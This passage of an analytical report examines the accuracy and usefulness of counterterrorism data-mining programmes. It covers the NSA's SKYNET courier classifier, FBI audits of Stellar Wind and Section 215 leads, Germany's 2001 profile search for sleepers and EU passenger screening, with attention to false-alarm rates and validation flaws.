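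The most serious limit is that the simulation assumed innocent people scored high only by chance, so one group member's false alarm was unrelated to the others' scores. The researchers thought this assumption "almost certainly false" in many real cases, because people who associate with one another tend to be alike in other ways. The aid worker in the earlier example might have colleagues who make the same trips to Peshawar. They would all score high in the first round, and averaging their scores would confirm the mistake. The method clears an isolated false alarm, but it would make these colleagues look like a cell.

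The invented groups were also tidier than real ones. Every hostile person's close associates were hostile too, and the links to innocent people went to strangers chosen at random. Victor, the bombing suspect in the earlier example, lives with Daniel, who knows nothing of the plot. Jensen's population has nobody like Daniel, but in a real one, averaging would raise his score because Victor's is high.

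Another tool, built at the University of Southern California, depends on a similar simplification. *The KOJAK Group Finder* (Adibi, Chalupsky and colleagues, 2004) describes a program that looks for hidden members of a known group in invented data. It starts with the known members, adds others by logical rules, then ranks further candidates by how closely their calls, emails and meetings correlate with those of the members. The ranking is meant to ignore weak coincidences, such as two strangers taking the same train every day. But a member's housemate or brother would rank high even if they had no part in the group.

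One of the logical rules treats anyone who took part in an attack as a member of a terrorist group. This worked in the designers' invented world, but the records of a real attack also include people such as the flight instructor, the landlord and the man who rented out the van. A program would need a definition of which kinds of involvement count.

Even the most elaborate test laboratories could not reproduce how terrorists react. Schrag and Goldfedder proposed a successor to IET's data generator in which simulated suspects would never notice surveillance and switch phones in response, and arrests would not break up groups, because every detection program had to face the same events for the scores to be comparable. The existing generator also gave every event of a given type the same chance of appearing in the evidence. Schrag and Goldfedder acknowledged that real intelligence is patchier,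 because agencies see a great deal of the people they are already watching and little of anyone else.

DARPA continued to fund synthetic data. In September 2017, the contractor IvySys began a four-year project to build software that could generate a trillion transactions. James DeBardelaben of IvySys said in Defense One's *How Fake Data Can Help the Pentagon Track Rogue Weapons* (2018) that real data could only train programs to spot existing threats, while synthetic data could prepare them for patterns that had not yet occurred. People still have to think of those patterns before they can be included in the data.

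Researchers can use simulations to compare methods and find where they fail, but not to determine the false positive rate for a real country, because the simulation's designers decide how much innocent people resemble terrorists.

### The NSA's test in Pakistan

The NSA's *SKYNET*, a set of slides dated June 5, 2012, describes how the agency built and tested its search for al-Qaeda couriers. The agency used real phone records, which showed when and where people used their phones but not what they said.

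The researchers began with a handful of phones they believed belonged to couriers and looked for others used in similar ways. They scored about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They stressed that they were not call chaining from known numbers. In this respect, SKYNET was a pattern-based search, even though its pattern came from known suspects.

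The NSA measured 80 features of each phone owner's movements and calls. Couriers, for example, travelled more than typical Pakistanis. *SKYNET* (2015), a second NSA presentation published by The Intercept, lists other signs the agency looked for, including phones that only received calls, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, and phones often switched off. Analysts could also search for people who had gone from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, or check whether a traveller was one or two hops from a suspect. The agency could thus combine the pattern search with ordinary link analysis.

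The test used seven courier phones, each a phone number paired with a SIM card's identity number. The researchers trained the program on six of them and checked whether it could pick out the seventh, repeating this until each phone had been left out once. For comparison, they drew 100,000 Pakistani phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

That assumption is reasonable. Even if 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a random sample of 100,000 would include only about two of them. If the program found those two, they would count as false alarms and make it look slightly worse than it was.

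The researchers' first program averaged the features of the known couriers and looked for phones close to that average. Early experiments suggested it would wrongly flag between 10% and 20% of innocent phones while missing the same share of couriers. It did much worse once they compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region. The choice of innocent people for comparison can evidently make a detector look far better than it is.

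The next test used a random forest, which builds many decision trees and combines their votes. Each tree is a series of questions about a phone, such as how often it changes city, and is trained on a different random part of the data. When the cutoff was set so that the program missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the randomly selected phones.

To get more training examples, the researchers searched NSA intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the phone numbers in them, and kept mobile phones with what they called "interesting" travel patterns. When they added these phones, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%, again with half the couriers missed.

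| Method | False alarm rate when half the couriers are missed | False alarms among 55 million phones | Phones already under surveillance in the top 500 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking phones at random | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Similarity to the average courier, best version | 20% | 11 million | not given | not given |
| Random forest trained on known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 | 1 |
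| Random forest with phones from intelligence reports added | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 | 6 |

The totals in the third column are each rate multiplied by 55 million. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also gives the figure of 99,000, which corresponds to the 0.18% rate, not the lower one. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 20.

The lower rate is impressive, and slightly better than the 0.01% Rudmin assumed in his calculation. Precision also depends on the number of couriers, which the slides don't give. If 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, the better program would flag 500 of them and 4,400 other phones, a precision of about 10%. With only 100 couriers, precision would be about 1%. At the 0.18% rate with 1,000 couriers, precision would be 0.5%.

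A list in which one phone in ten belonged to an al-Qaeda courier would be valuable to an intelligence agency, but it would also contain thousands of innocent people. The estimate of false alarms rests on only eight phones, or 0.008% of 100,000 random phones. Chance could easily have made that number four or fifteen, and the total for the whole country would then be 2,200 or 8,250.

One measure also got worse with the added training data. The researchers ranked each set-aside courier among the random phones, then averaged one divided by each courier's position. The average fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14. This would happen if more couriers came near the top of the list while the best-placed ones dropped a few positions.

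### Phones already under surveillance

The researchers had no list of Pakistan's couriers to check the 55 million scores against, so they counted how many of the highest-scoring phones the NSA was already monitoring, or had "tasked" in its terms. With the added training data, the NSA was already monitoring 21 of the top 500 phones and 6 of the top 100. Picking at random would have produced less than one in either case. The researchers took this as a sign that they were "on the right track".

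The share of flagged phones that the NSA already monitored, 6 in 100, is 46 times the rate expected by chance, which suggests the method detected some real pattern. But the NSA monitors a phone because an analyst thinks its owner may be useful to watch, and that person may be a courier, a courier's relative, or someone who merely talks to militants. The figures for random picks imply that the agency was already monitoring about 13 in every 10,000 active Pakistani phones, too many for all their owners to plausibly be al-Qaeda couriers.

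The comparison is also partly circular. If analysts chose phones to monitor because the owners travelled between certain cities, a program that looks for the same travel will agree with them. The phones from intelligence reports make this more likely, because the researchers kept only those with travel patterns that already interested them. The researchers also did not state on the slides whether they removed the phones used for training from the list before counting. If any stayed in, the program was counted as finding phones it had been trained on.

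The measure can also understate the program's accuracy, because a previously unknown courier would be its most valuable discovery but would count as an error. The NSA was not monitoring 94 of the top 100 phones. Any number of them, from none to all 94, might have belonged to undiscovered couriers, and only investigating their owners could have shown how many.

### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide lists the probable owner of a high-scoring phone as Ahmad Zaidan, who was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. It describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he works for Al Jazeera.

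His phone had the highest score among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. Gorilla Radio Blog's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016), a copy of an Ars Technica article, calls him the highest-rated target overall, but the slide does not support this.

Security Affairs' *Skynet, the US top-secret program to track terrorists* attributes his score to his movements and to his dealings with al-Qaeda and Taliban leaders. The researchers did not show which features mattered most, but his movements alone could explain much of the score. Couriers carry messages between people who avoid the phone, so they often travel to the cities where those people or their contacts live. A journalist who interviews the same people makes the same trips. A program that has only phone records has no feature that distinguishes the two.

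Zaidan's contact with militants was part of his job, so this error came from innocent contact. The NSA had even identified his employer correctly.

SKYNET probably wasn't what first put him under suspicion. The copy of the slide published by The Intercept includes an identification number from TIDE, the US government's central database of suspected terrorists, so he was already in it when the researchers wrote the presentation. Privacy SOS's *MIT and Harvard worked with NSA on SKYNET project* quotes The Intercept's report that the government had put him on a watchlist. His high score may have looked like confirmation that the program worked, but his reporting could have led to both the earlier suspicion and the score. If the NSA was also monitoring his phone, he may have been one of the 21 that the researchers counted as evidence of success.

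### Patrick Ball's criticism

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made the best-known criticism of the test. He told Ars Technica that there were very few known terrorists to train and test the program on, and that the NSA's assessment was worthless if it had used the same records for both.

The NSA's researchers set each courier's phone aside in turn before training, so they did not test the program on the same data they had used to train it. This is a standard way to test a program when examples are scarce.

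The researchers trained the program on 100,000 random phones as examples of ordinary Pakistanis, and they also measured the false alarm rate on 100,000 random phones. It is unclear from the slides whether these were the same phones. If they were, Ball was right about that half of the test. A random forest can fit its training data almost perfectly, so a phone labeled innocent in training will nearly always get a low score when it is tested again. Only the courier would be new to the program, and he would stand out partly for that reason. The false alarm rate among phones not used in training could then be much higher than 0.18% or 0.008%.

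The run on all 55 million phones is some evidence that the program had not just memorised its examples. Nearly all of those phones were new to it, yet the 500 it ranked highest included 33 times as many monitored phones as expected by chance. For the reasons already given, the result is only weak evidence that the program could find couriers.

Ball's complaint about the small number of terrorists is stronger. If a test catches four couriers out of seven, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 18% to 90%. The claim that the program misses half the couriers is therefore little more than a guess. The false alarm rates depend on that claim, because the researchers chose the cutoff to match it.

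The seven couriers may have been fewer than seven people. The researchers counted pairs of a phone number and a SIM identity, and the NSA believed that couriers often changed SIM cards. If two of the pairs belonged to one man, a program trained on one would easily find the other. All seven also served al-Qaeda's senior leaders and may have travelled similar routes. The test measured how well the program found another courier like these, which is a narrower task than finding couriers in general.

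Ball was milder in messages to SC Magazine. He called the random forest a good algorithm but said the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. Jim Treinen of the security firm ProtectWise agreed that so little training data could make the results too optimistic. These criticisms of the slides are fair, and the slides describe their findings as preliminary.

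### Scores and strikes

The slides contain no evidence that a SKYNET score by itself ever led to a drone strike, though the title of the Ars Technica article raised the possibility that SKYNET was killing thousands of innocent people. The United States was carrying out drone strikes in Pakistan in these years, and phone intelligence could help choose the targets.

But their contents suggest that analysts stood between the two. The second SKYNET presentation calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate the travel reports, add to them and decide which to pursue. It also describes the next steps, such as checking who else was at a suspected meeting place and whether the phones there shared contacts. The Intercept's *GHOSTMACHINE*, another set of NSA slides, presents behaviour scores as a way of ranking leads, because analysts had too many numbers of "possible interest". Treinen also thought the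 program was more likely to be used for advice than for decisions, though he admitted that this was partly a hope.

Popular Science puts the deaths from American drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994, far fewer than the 99,000 phones that the first version would have flagged, so the government was plainly not treating every match as a target. A high score might still have influenced an analyst's decision about a particular man, and the slides do not show what happened to the owners of the highest-scoring phones.

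## What audits found about the NSA's phone-record programmes

The SKYNET slides go no further than a list of high-scoring phones in Pakistan. In the United States, the NSA sent its leads to the FBI, which keeps files on what it investigates, so auditors could later find out what happened to many of those leads. A lead, which NSA and FBI staff also called a tipper, was a phone number or e-mail address that the NSA passed on because a search had connected it with a suspect.

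*A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the department's Office of the Inspector General, gives the fullest account of how the leads were passed on. It covers Stellar Wind, the programme that President Bush authorised in October 2001. The government later released the report with many passages blacked out.

### From the NSA to a field office

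Each search started from a phone number, called a seed. The NSA analyst who chose it had to point to facts suggesting that someone had used the number for communications related to international terrorism, and a shift coordinator usually reviewed the choice. Software then followed the seed's contacts outward for up to three hops. The NSA reported that by the end of 2006 its analysts had retrieved only 0.001% of the data collected. But the collection was enormous, and three hops can take in a great many people. In the first months the agency passed on most of the American numbers that had been in contact with a seed, along with American numbers two and three hops out.

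Each NSA report had two parts, separated by a dashed line called a tearline. The part above the line described how the NSA had obtained the information, and only FBI staff cleared for Stellar Wind could read it. The part below gave the American number and the dates of the contact, and the FBI could send that part to its field offices.

At FBI headquarters, two analysts handled the reports. For each number, one of them searched FBI files and public databases for the subscriber's name and wrote a message to the field office covering the number's area. The analysts described the source as "established and reliable" and told agents not to use the information in affidavits or in court. Most of the early messages were "Action leads", which the field office had to investigate and report back on. The first messages went out under the file number of a drug investigation, which confused some of the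 offices.

For about a year from February 2002, a single analyst did this work. Her managers had her take each day's reports from headquarters to the NSA, write the messages there, and return to headquarters to get them approved. She thought the arrangement was "for show".

Each of these messages gave an agent a phone number, a date and an order to investigate. The agent usually could not tell who the foreign suspect was, how often the two phones had been in contact, or how the government knew. Agents who rang headquarters to ask were told only that the source was reliable. One of them, in Chicago, thought the leads "stupid". In September 2002 he took charge of the unit that distributed them and sent an agent to the NSA to explain what field offices needed to know. He said the reports improved.

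The secrecy also made some useful leads look worthless. Agents complained that headquarters was sending them numbers they were already investigating. One headquarters analyst said the new information in such a lead was the number's connection to a foreign suspect. He could not tell the agent this without revealing the source, so the agent concluded that the lead had been copied from an old file.

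From October 2003, the agent's task was to carry out a "threat assessment", which meant searching FBI, commercial and local government databases for the subscriber and often interviewing the person. Agents asked about contacts in certain countries and with specific numbers, but could not explain why they were asking. Most people cooperated. The office usually told headquarters that the number had no connection to terrorism and that it considered the lead closed. None of the agents whom the inspector general's staff interviewed could recall opening an investigation because of a threat assessment.

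Interviews in Seattle revealed one cause of these false connections. Some residents had received calls from a foreign number that a suspected terrorist used, but the callers were often relatives abroad who had no phone at home and rang from shops there with a prepaid service. The call records were accurate, and the intelligence about the suspect may have been too, but the NSA had in effect treated a shared phone as one person, which is a failure of entity resolution. A search that starts from such a phone will connect the suspect to the families of everyone who calls from the shop.

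Ten field offices received half of the leads sent out in 2005. The leads went mostly to large offices with big counterterrorism programmes, such as New York and Los Angeles, and to offices whose areas had significant Middle Eastern populations, such as Detroit.

### The FBI's two studies

In December 2005 the New York Times revealed that the NSA was intercepting some international calls without warrants. On January 17, 2006, it ran a story headlined "Spy Agency Data After Sept. 11 Led F.B.I. to Dead Ends". Unnamed FBI agents complained that the leads were vague and so numerous that they spent much effort on "dry leads".

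Members of Congress were by then asking what Stellar Wind had achieved, and the FBI wanted a number to give them. About thirty of its analysts spent a week in January 2006 going through a random sample of the phone numbers and e-mail addresses that the NSA had supplied from the start of the programme to the end of 2005. They counted a lead as significant if it led to any of three results:

- the identification of a terrorist
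- the deportation of a suspected terrorist from the United States
- the development of an informant who could report on terrorists

Opening an investigation was not enough for a lead to count as significant. When an analyst judged a lead significant, a second analyst reviewed that judgment, and the head of the unit made the final decision.

| What happened to the sampled leads | Share |
|---|---|
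| FBI headquarters judged them insignificant and never sent them to a field office | 28% |
| A field office received them but reported no result | 22% |
| A field office reported a result that did not count as significant | about 49% |
| Significant | 1.2% |

So about one lead in 83 was significant. Leaving out the leads with no reported result and those that headquarters held back raises the share to about one in 42. Both figures only approximate the precision of the NSA's searches. The three results include some people who were not targets, since an informant who can report on terrorists need not be a terrorist. But the analysts also assumed that offices which reported nothing had found nothing, and they generally left out leads that offices could use at their discretion, some of which had helped with existing cases.

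The study still supports the argument for starting from a seed. If one person in 300,000 is a plotter, a list on which one name in 83 leads to something useful is thousands of times better than picking people at random. But that improvement came from the seeds, before agents investigated anyone, and nearly every name on the list still led to nothing useful.

Several of the significant leads concerned people the FBI was already investigating. One lead added a link to a known terrorist, and the office upgraded its inquiry to a full investigation. Another led to an investigation of someone who used an e-mail address the NSA had supplied and was later arrested and pleaded guilty. The number of leads is blacked out in the released version, so outsiders cannot calculate how many people the 1.2% represents.

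The second study was done because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had asked what the bulk collection of e-mail records was producing. It applied the same test to every e-mail address that the NSA had supplied between August 2004 and January 2006, and found no significant leads. This is limited evidence, because many of the investigations were unfinished and some of the leads had only just gone out. The study also left out phone numbers, which made up most of the leads and which, according to two FBI managers, field agents found the most valuable.

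The FBI could hardly have counted Stellar Wind's results thoroughly, because until October 2004 it did not require field offices to report what they found. Its analysts considered asking the offices what had become of the leads, but rejected the idea because the questions might have exposed the programme. FBI leaders nevertheless concluded that the programme was "of value", partly because of a study that had found 98.8% of the leads not to be significant.

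### What users of the leads thought

The FBI staff stationed at the NSA strongly supported Stellar Wind. Several said it had helped to identify unknown suspects, but they could not name a case. Officials who ran terrorism investigations at headquarters called it "one tool of many". The harshest critics were supervisors in the two field offices that the Justice Department's inspector general visited. One said headquarters had turned the offices into "insurance carriers", fully responsible for every lead but without enough detail to rank them. Another said very few of the leads would have been a priority without their special status.

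The inspector general's staff also looked at five investigations that the NSA and the FBI had often cited as successes. The leads helped in some of them. One set of leads prompted a series of inquiries, and in most of these the FBI decided that the contacts had nothing to do with terrorism. Because of one of these leads, agents upgraded an existing inquiry to a full investigation, obtained emergency authority for electronic surveillance and interviewed the suspect several times, but they found no link to terrorists.

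Another of the five included a case of mistaken identity. FBI agents had followed the wrong person, found that person's phone number in public sources, and obtained emergency authority to tap it. They asked the NSA to trace the number's contacts, and the NSA began intercepting its calls the same day. Contact chaining found no link to any known terrorist's number, which correctly suggested that something was wrong, and agents watching the suspect in person later confirmed the error.

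The NSA recommended that the FBI cite a third investigation as a success, and the FBI's briefing papers called the lead "instrumental" in the decision to open a full investigation. But the FBI's Counterterrorism Division told the inspector general that the lead had played no part.

The inspector general concluded that Stellar Wind had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work, though its information had value in some cases. A joint review by the Inspectors General of the Justice and Defense Departments, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2009) found that other agencies knew even less about what they had gained. The CIA had not systematically recorded how it used the reports, and its inspector general could not determine how useful they were. CIA analysts said that many reports were vague or lacked context, so they relied on other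 sources. People in different agencies tended to cite the same few successes.

### Twelve success stories

After Edward Snowden revealed the bulk collection of American phone records under Section 215 in June 2013, intelligence officials defended their surveillance with a list of 54 events in which they said it had "contributed to a success story". Only twelve of the 54 involved Section 215. The rest concerned a separate programme that intercepted the communications of foreigners abroad.

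The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member federal agency, had access to classified files when it examined the twelve cases for its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The Board listed seven ways such a programme could be useful and counted how often each had occurred, with some cases able to fall under more than one.

| Use of the phone records | Cases among the twelve |
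|---|---|
| Establishing that a foreign suspect or plot had no phone contacts in the United States | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects | 7 |
| Ranking leads quickly when an attack might be close | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made "a concrete difference" to the outcome of an investigation. Where the records had added details, the FBI had nearly always obtained the same information in other ways.

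Officials most often mentioned the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. On September 6 and 7 the NSA, which was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier's e-mail in Pakistan, intercepted urgent messages from someone in the United States asking how to mix explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and began watching him around the clock. He drove to New York, learned from an acquaintance that the police were asking about him, gave up the plan and flew home. The FBI arrested him on September 19.

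Phone records gave the FBI a list of Zazi's calls and, later, further leads, but they did not identify his associates in New York or the apartments where police found bomb components. The one concrete result was a previously unknown phone number for a fellow plotter, Adis Medunjanin, whom the FBI already knew about. The FBI did not arrest him until the following January, so getting his number a little sooner made no apparent difference.

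The Board reached much the same view of two other public cases. In one, the FBI uncovered an early plan to bomb the New York Stock Exchange after the NSA found a link between an extremist in Yemen and a man in Kansas City. The other involved David Headley, who helped organise the 2008 attack in Mumbai and plotted against a Danish newspaper. In both, the NSA queried the phone records only after other methods had identified the suspects, and the numbers it supplied matched what the FBI found independently.

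The exception was Basaaly Moalin. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that an unknown number in San Diego was indirectly connected to a number in Somalia, which the NSA was tracking because of its association with the militant group al-Shabaab. The San Diego number was Moalin's, and the FBI found that he had sent money to support a foreign terrorist organisation. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought that the FBI might well have found him anyway. His case shows that contact chaining can find someone through an intermediary, but it is the only such case the Board found in seven years of collection.

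### What bulk collection added

Much of the argument about Section 215 concerned the method of collection, because the government could already obtain phone records without it. The FBI could demand a suspect's records from a phone company with a subpoena or a national security letter, an administrative order that needs no judge. To justify bulk collection, its supporters had to show that it did something subpoenas and letters could not.

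The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board accepted that the NSA's phone-record programme had three practical advantages over requesting records from phone companies. It was faster, because the records were already in the NSA's database when a number came under suspicion. It went back further, since the NSA kept records for five years while the rules required phone companies to keep them for only eighteen months. It also covered more people, because a demand to a phone company normally returned only a suspect's direct contacts, while the NSA could also see the contacts of those contacts.

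The Board gave an example of the extra hop helping to set innocent people aside. A suspect often calls three numbers. Those numbers' own records show that two of them also call each other, always around the time one of them has been in touch with the suspect. The third has no connection with any of the suspect's other contacts. Investigators could then concentrate on the two and leave the third for later. With only the suspect's calls, they could not tell the three numbers apart.

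This is the best technical argument for searching two hops out, and it does not depend on finding new suspects. Such a search would not clear everyone, because a suspect's brother and sister also phone each other, and may do so whenever one of them has heard from him. The Board also found no case in which the greater speed, history or breadth had produced a result that the government could not have achieved otherwise. It noted that at least one phone company could trace contacts two hops out for the FBI, although only in that company's own records.

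According to the Cato Institute, President Obama's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies also concluded, in December 2013, that the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks". The Washington think tank New America studied 225 people whom it linked to al-Qaeda or similar groups and whom the government had accused of terrorism since September 11. It reported in January 2014 that phone records collected under Section 215 had played an identifiable role in starting at most 1.8% of the cases, or about four. Most had begun with informants, tips from the public and other ordinary methods. New America relied on public sources such as court records, which might not mention secret intelligence, but the Board had access to the secret files and found no greater role for the programme.

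Two of the Board's members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, opposed its recommendation to end the programme. Brand argued against judging a preventive programme by whether it has already stopped an unknown attack. She saw the main benefit as having the records at hand when investigators faced another large plot.

The record gives this argument only limited support. The four cases in which the NSA rushed numbers to the FBI come closest to the emergency Brand had in mind, and the numbers did not help to disrupt an attack in any of them. But four cases are too few to rule out that speed might matter in another. Brand's claim is hard to test because large attacks are so rare, which also makes it hard to train a program to detect terrorists.

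### Fifteen reports from a billion records

Congress ended the bulk collection with the USA Freedom Act of 2015. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA asked them for those connected with approved seeds. The volume was still very large because a search two hops out takes in so many numbers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in its 2020 review of the new programme that the NSA received more than 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018. These totals include duplicates and numbers that businesses used for marketing. The 2018 records covered more than 19 million different phone numbers.

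The NSA produced fifteen intelligence reports from these records. Two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze, wrote that the FBI had found the reports largely redundant and had received new information only twice. Two other members, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, put the cost at more than $100 million over three years. That is about $7 million for each report, or about $50 million for each time the FBI learned something new.

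Bamzai and Nitze did not think the number of reports was a fair measure by itself, because records of who called whom cannot be expected to yield as many reports as the contents of the calls. They also attributed part of the poor result to changes in technology since the earlier programme. Internet messaging apps leave no call records with phone companies, so searches of those records miss more of people's contacts as they switch to apps. This explanation supports contact chaining as a method but weakens the case for applying it to phone companies' records.

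The NSA had repeated trouble with inaccurate data and with following the rules, and it stopped the programme before the Board had finished its review. By then, according to *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein*, the agency had also decommissioned the equipment that gathered the records.

### What the audits could not count

Robert Mueller, FBI director from 2001 to 2013, told the Justice Department's inspector general that he would not judge a programme by "the percentage of hits". A low percentage does not settle whether a programme is worthwhile, since a missed plot could do enough harm to justify 83 checks for one useful result. But Mueller also said that after September 11 "no lead goes unaddressed", which assumes that the FBI has enough agents to investigate them all. The inspector general recommended that the FBI regularly review whether to spend its limited resources on investigating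 every lead. The audits did not measure what the agents would otherwise have found, so they cannot show whether the leads were worth the time.

Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when Stellar Wind began, and other senior officials told the inspectors general that the programme had closed a gap between foreign and domestic intelligence, in which calls between terrorists abroad and people in the United States had been missed. Hayden told the Senate in 2006 that if the programme had existed before September 11, the NSA would almost certainly have identified and located Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi.

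There was a gap, and the two men did fall within it for more than a year. But the government already held enough information to look for them, including al-Hazmi's name and his visa. It failed to pass that information on and follow it up, and a programme so secret that FBI agents could not learn where their leads came from did not obviously help with that. Hayden's claim also relies on hindsight about the two men's importance. In 2001 the FBI would have received their numbers among thousands of others.

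Other benefits, such as deterrence, would not appear in any file. In a 2007 briefing for senators, the FBI argued that success should include plots that never formed because an investigation had disrupted them. Terrorists who suspect that someone is recording their contacts may stop using the phone, which would slow them down. However, Stellar Wind was secret until December 2005, so for its first four years it could deter only people who guessed that it existed. Deterrence also makes the leads worse, because anyone who gives up the phone disappears from the records.

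Another claimed benefit was reassurance. Hayden said that Stellar Wind had helped to establish that terrorists were not as embedded in the United States as officials had feared. But nobody knew what share of terrorists the searches missed, so finding few did not establish that there were few. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board also gave some credit for reassurance in the five cases where the records indicated that a foreign suspect had no American contacts, which can save investigators a great deal of work. These cases are sounder evidence because they concern particular suspects and phones, though a suspect may have used a different phone or sent an e-mail.

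Some uses went unrecorded. A CIA officer might read a report, remember a name and recognise it a month later in another file. Mueller said that the FBI could not measure a programme's effect without tagging each lead and following it through every investigation, which it had not done. Missing records make any programme look less useful than it was, but they cannot explain why people who had worked with the leads for years could so rarely name a case in which one had mattered.

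Even when agents cleared someone, they sent headquarters what they had learned, which could include the person's address, employer, foreign travel and relatives. The FBI kept this information in its databases. The inspector general recommended that the Justice Department start counting how many threat assessments the leads prompted, how many of those became investigations, and how much information the FBI was keeping about Americans it had found to be no threat.

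## What mass screening of residents and travellers found

The NSA's leads came from searches that began with a suspect's phone number. Police and border agencies have also screened whole populations by comparing everyone in a public register or on a passenger list with a profile or watchlist. Officials in Germany, the European Union and the United States have published enough figures to check how many of the matches were correct.

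### Germany's search for sleepers

Some of the September 11 attackers had lived in Germany, and the police feared that others like them were still there. These "sleepers" would be people prepared to commit an attack who meanwhile obeyed the law and tried not to stand out. To find them, the police used Rasterfahndung, or profile search, in which a computer searches registers for everyone with a set list of traits.

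The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) credited the method with one earlier success. It said a profile search in the late 1970s led to a Frankfurt flat that the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, was using as a hideout, and officers arrested a member there. The group adapted once the search became public.

The fullest account of the 2001 search is in the ruling on its legality by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht), *Beschluss des Ersten Senats vom 4. April 2006* (2006). A committee of police and intelligence agencies drew up the profile, which covered Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were or had been students and came from one of a list of mainly Muslim countries. Police in each state collected data from universities, residents' registration offices and the central register of foreigners. They sent the BKA 31,988 matching records, which it put in a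 national database called "Schläfer" (sleepers).

About a third of those records came from North Rhine-Westphalia, and the ruling follows that state's search from start to finish.

| Stage of the search in North Rhine-Westphalia | Number |
|---|---|
| Records collected | 5,233,721 |
| Records the computer matched to the profile | 11,004 |
| Matched records that should not have been on the list | 1,185 |
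| People also found in the BKA's comparison files | 816 |
| Cases that police examined closely | 72 |
| People who faced further police measures | 8 |
| Criminal proceedings | 0 |

More than one in ten matches did not meet the search's own criteria. Some of these records belonged to women, and others to Christians or to people whose religion was unknown. Police noticed the errors only after a courier had taken all 11,004 records to the BKA, three days after a court approved the search.

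The BKA then compared its database with files on 200,000 to 300,000 people in other groups, such as holders of pilot's licences and people who needed security clearance under the Atomic Energy Act. The program reported a match when two details agreed, such as a name and a birth date, or even just a name and a country of birth. Two men called Mohammed Ahmed who were both born in Egypt would therefore match. Officers in Düsseldorf compared the records on screen and confirmed that in 816 of the matches both records concerned the same person.

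If the eight people who faced further measures count as correct results, the list's precision was about one in 1,400. This figure is probably too high, since none of the eight was prosecuted. The Court knew of no case in Germany in which the search had uncovered a sleeper or led to charges. The 32,000 may still have included sleepers, because the police did not investigate everyone on the list.

Even if every sleeper had fitted this profile, it would have produced a poor list. It reduced 5.2 million records to 11,004, so if ten sleepers had lived in the state, about one name in 1,100 would have belonged to a sleeper. The police could hardly have made the profile sharper, because sleepers, by definition, behave like everyone else. The Red Army Faction's members had habits that gave them away, and the Court drew the same contrast between sleepers and offenders whose behaviour departs from the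 norm.

The BKA replied that it had never expected to find many attackers, and that the chance of stopping even a few justified the effort. It said the search had produced useful leads, contributed to several investigations, identified people who belonged to the "Islamist scene", and allowed the authorities to act against some suspects under immigration and administrative law. The Court observed that the BKA did not say the search had exposed a single potential terrorist. Belonging to the "Islamist scene" is also a much broader category than being a sleeper, and finding some radicals among 32,000 young Muslim men does not show that the profile worked better than chance.

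The police also had better starting points. When they applied for permission to search, they told the court in Düsseldorf that they suspected 42 people in the state of supporting Osama bin Laden's network or being in contact with it. The man who later challenged the search pointed out that nobody had heard of any police action against the 42.

### The Constitutional Court's ruling

The complainant was a Moroccan student at the University of Duisburg. The lower courts rejected his complaint. They reasoned that the worse a possible attack is, the less likely it has to be before the police may act, and that after September 11 even a remote possibility was enough.

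The Constitutional Court overturned their decisions on April 4, 2006. The official translation of its ruling, *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (Federal Constitutional Court, 2006), shows that false alarms alone did not decide the case. The judges considered the method suitable even if it "only yields useful intelligence in comparatively few cases." They also accepted that the police may show a lower probability when the threat is graver, but held that "the requirement of sufficient probability cannot be dispensed with", however grave the threat. Police may run such a search only when specific facts point to a specific danger, such as an attack in preparation. The general threat of terrorism since September 11 does not meet that test.

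The Federal Constitutional Court also counted the selection of about 11,000 people for further checks as an interference with their rights, even before the police acted on the matches, because it made further investigation of them more likely. It added that a publicly known search for Muslim foreigners could stigmatise them. The state's data protection commissioner thought that male students of foreign origin had probably met more prejudice since the search when they looked for a flat or a job, but she had not measured this.

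She also objected that a search this slow would do little to prevent an attack that really was imminent. The BKA finished its comparisons in March 2003, about seventeen months after the court order.

### Air passengers in the European Union

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send governments passengers' booking details, known as passenger name records (PNR). These can include the route, luggage, travel agency and method of payment. Each country has a Passenger Information Unit that checks the bookings before the flight (European Commission, 2020).

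One check compares passengers with lists of people the police are already looking for, such as the Schengen Information System, which European countries share. The other is a pattern-based search that applies rules about suspicious travel. A rule might pick out passengers who paid cash at the last minute for a route that drug smugglers use, or whose luggage does not suit the length of their trip.

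The directive bans rules based on religion or ethnic origin, so the German profile of 2001 would be unlawful under it. Four countries had failed to write this ban into their own law correctly. The directive also requires staff to review every automated match before they pass it to the police or border authorities.

In 2019, automated checks flagged 0.59% of passengers, and staff forwarded 0.11% of passengers after review. Staff therefore rejected 81% of the flags, compared with 84% in 2018.

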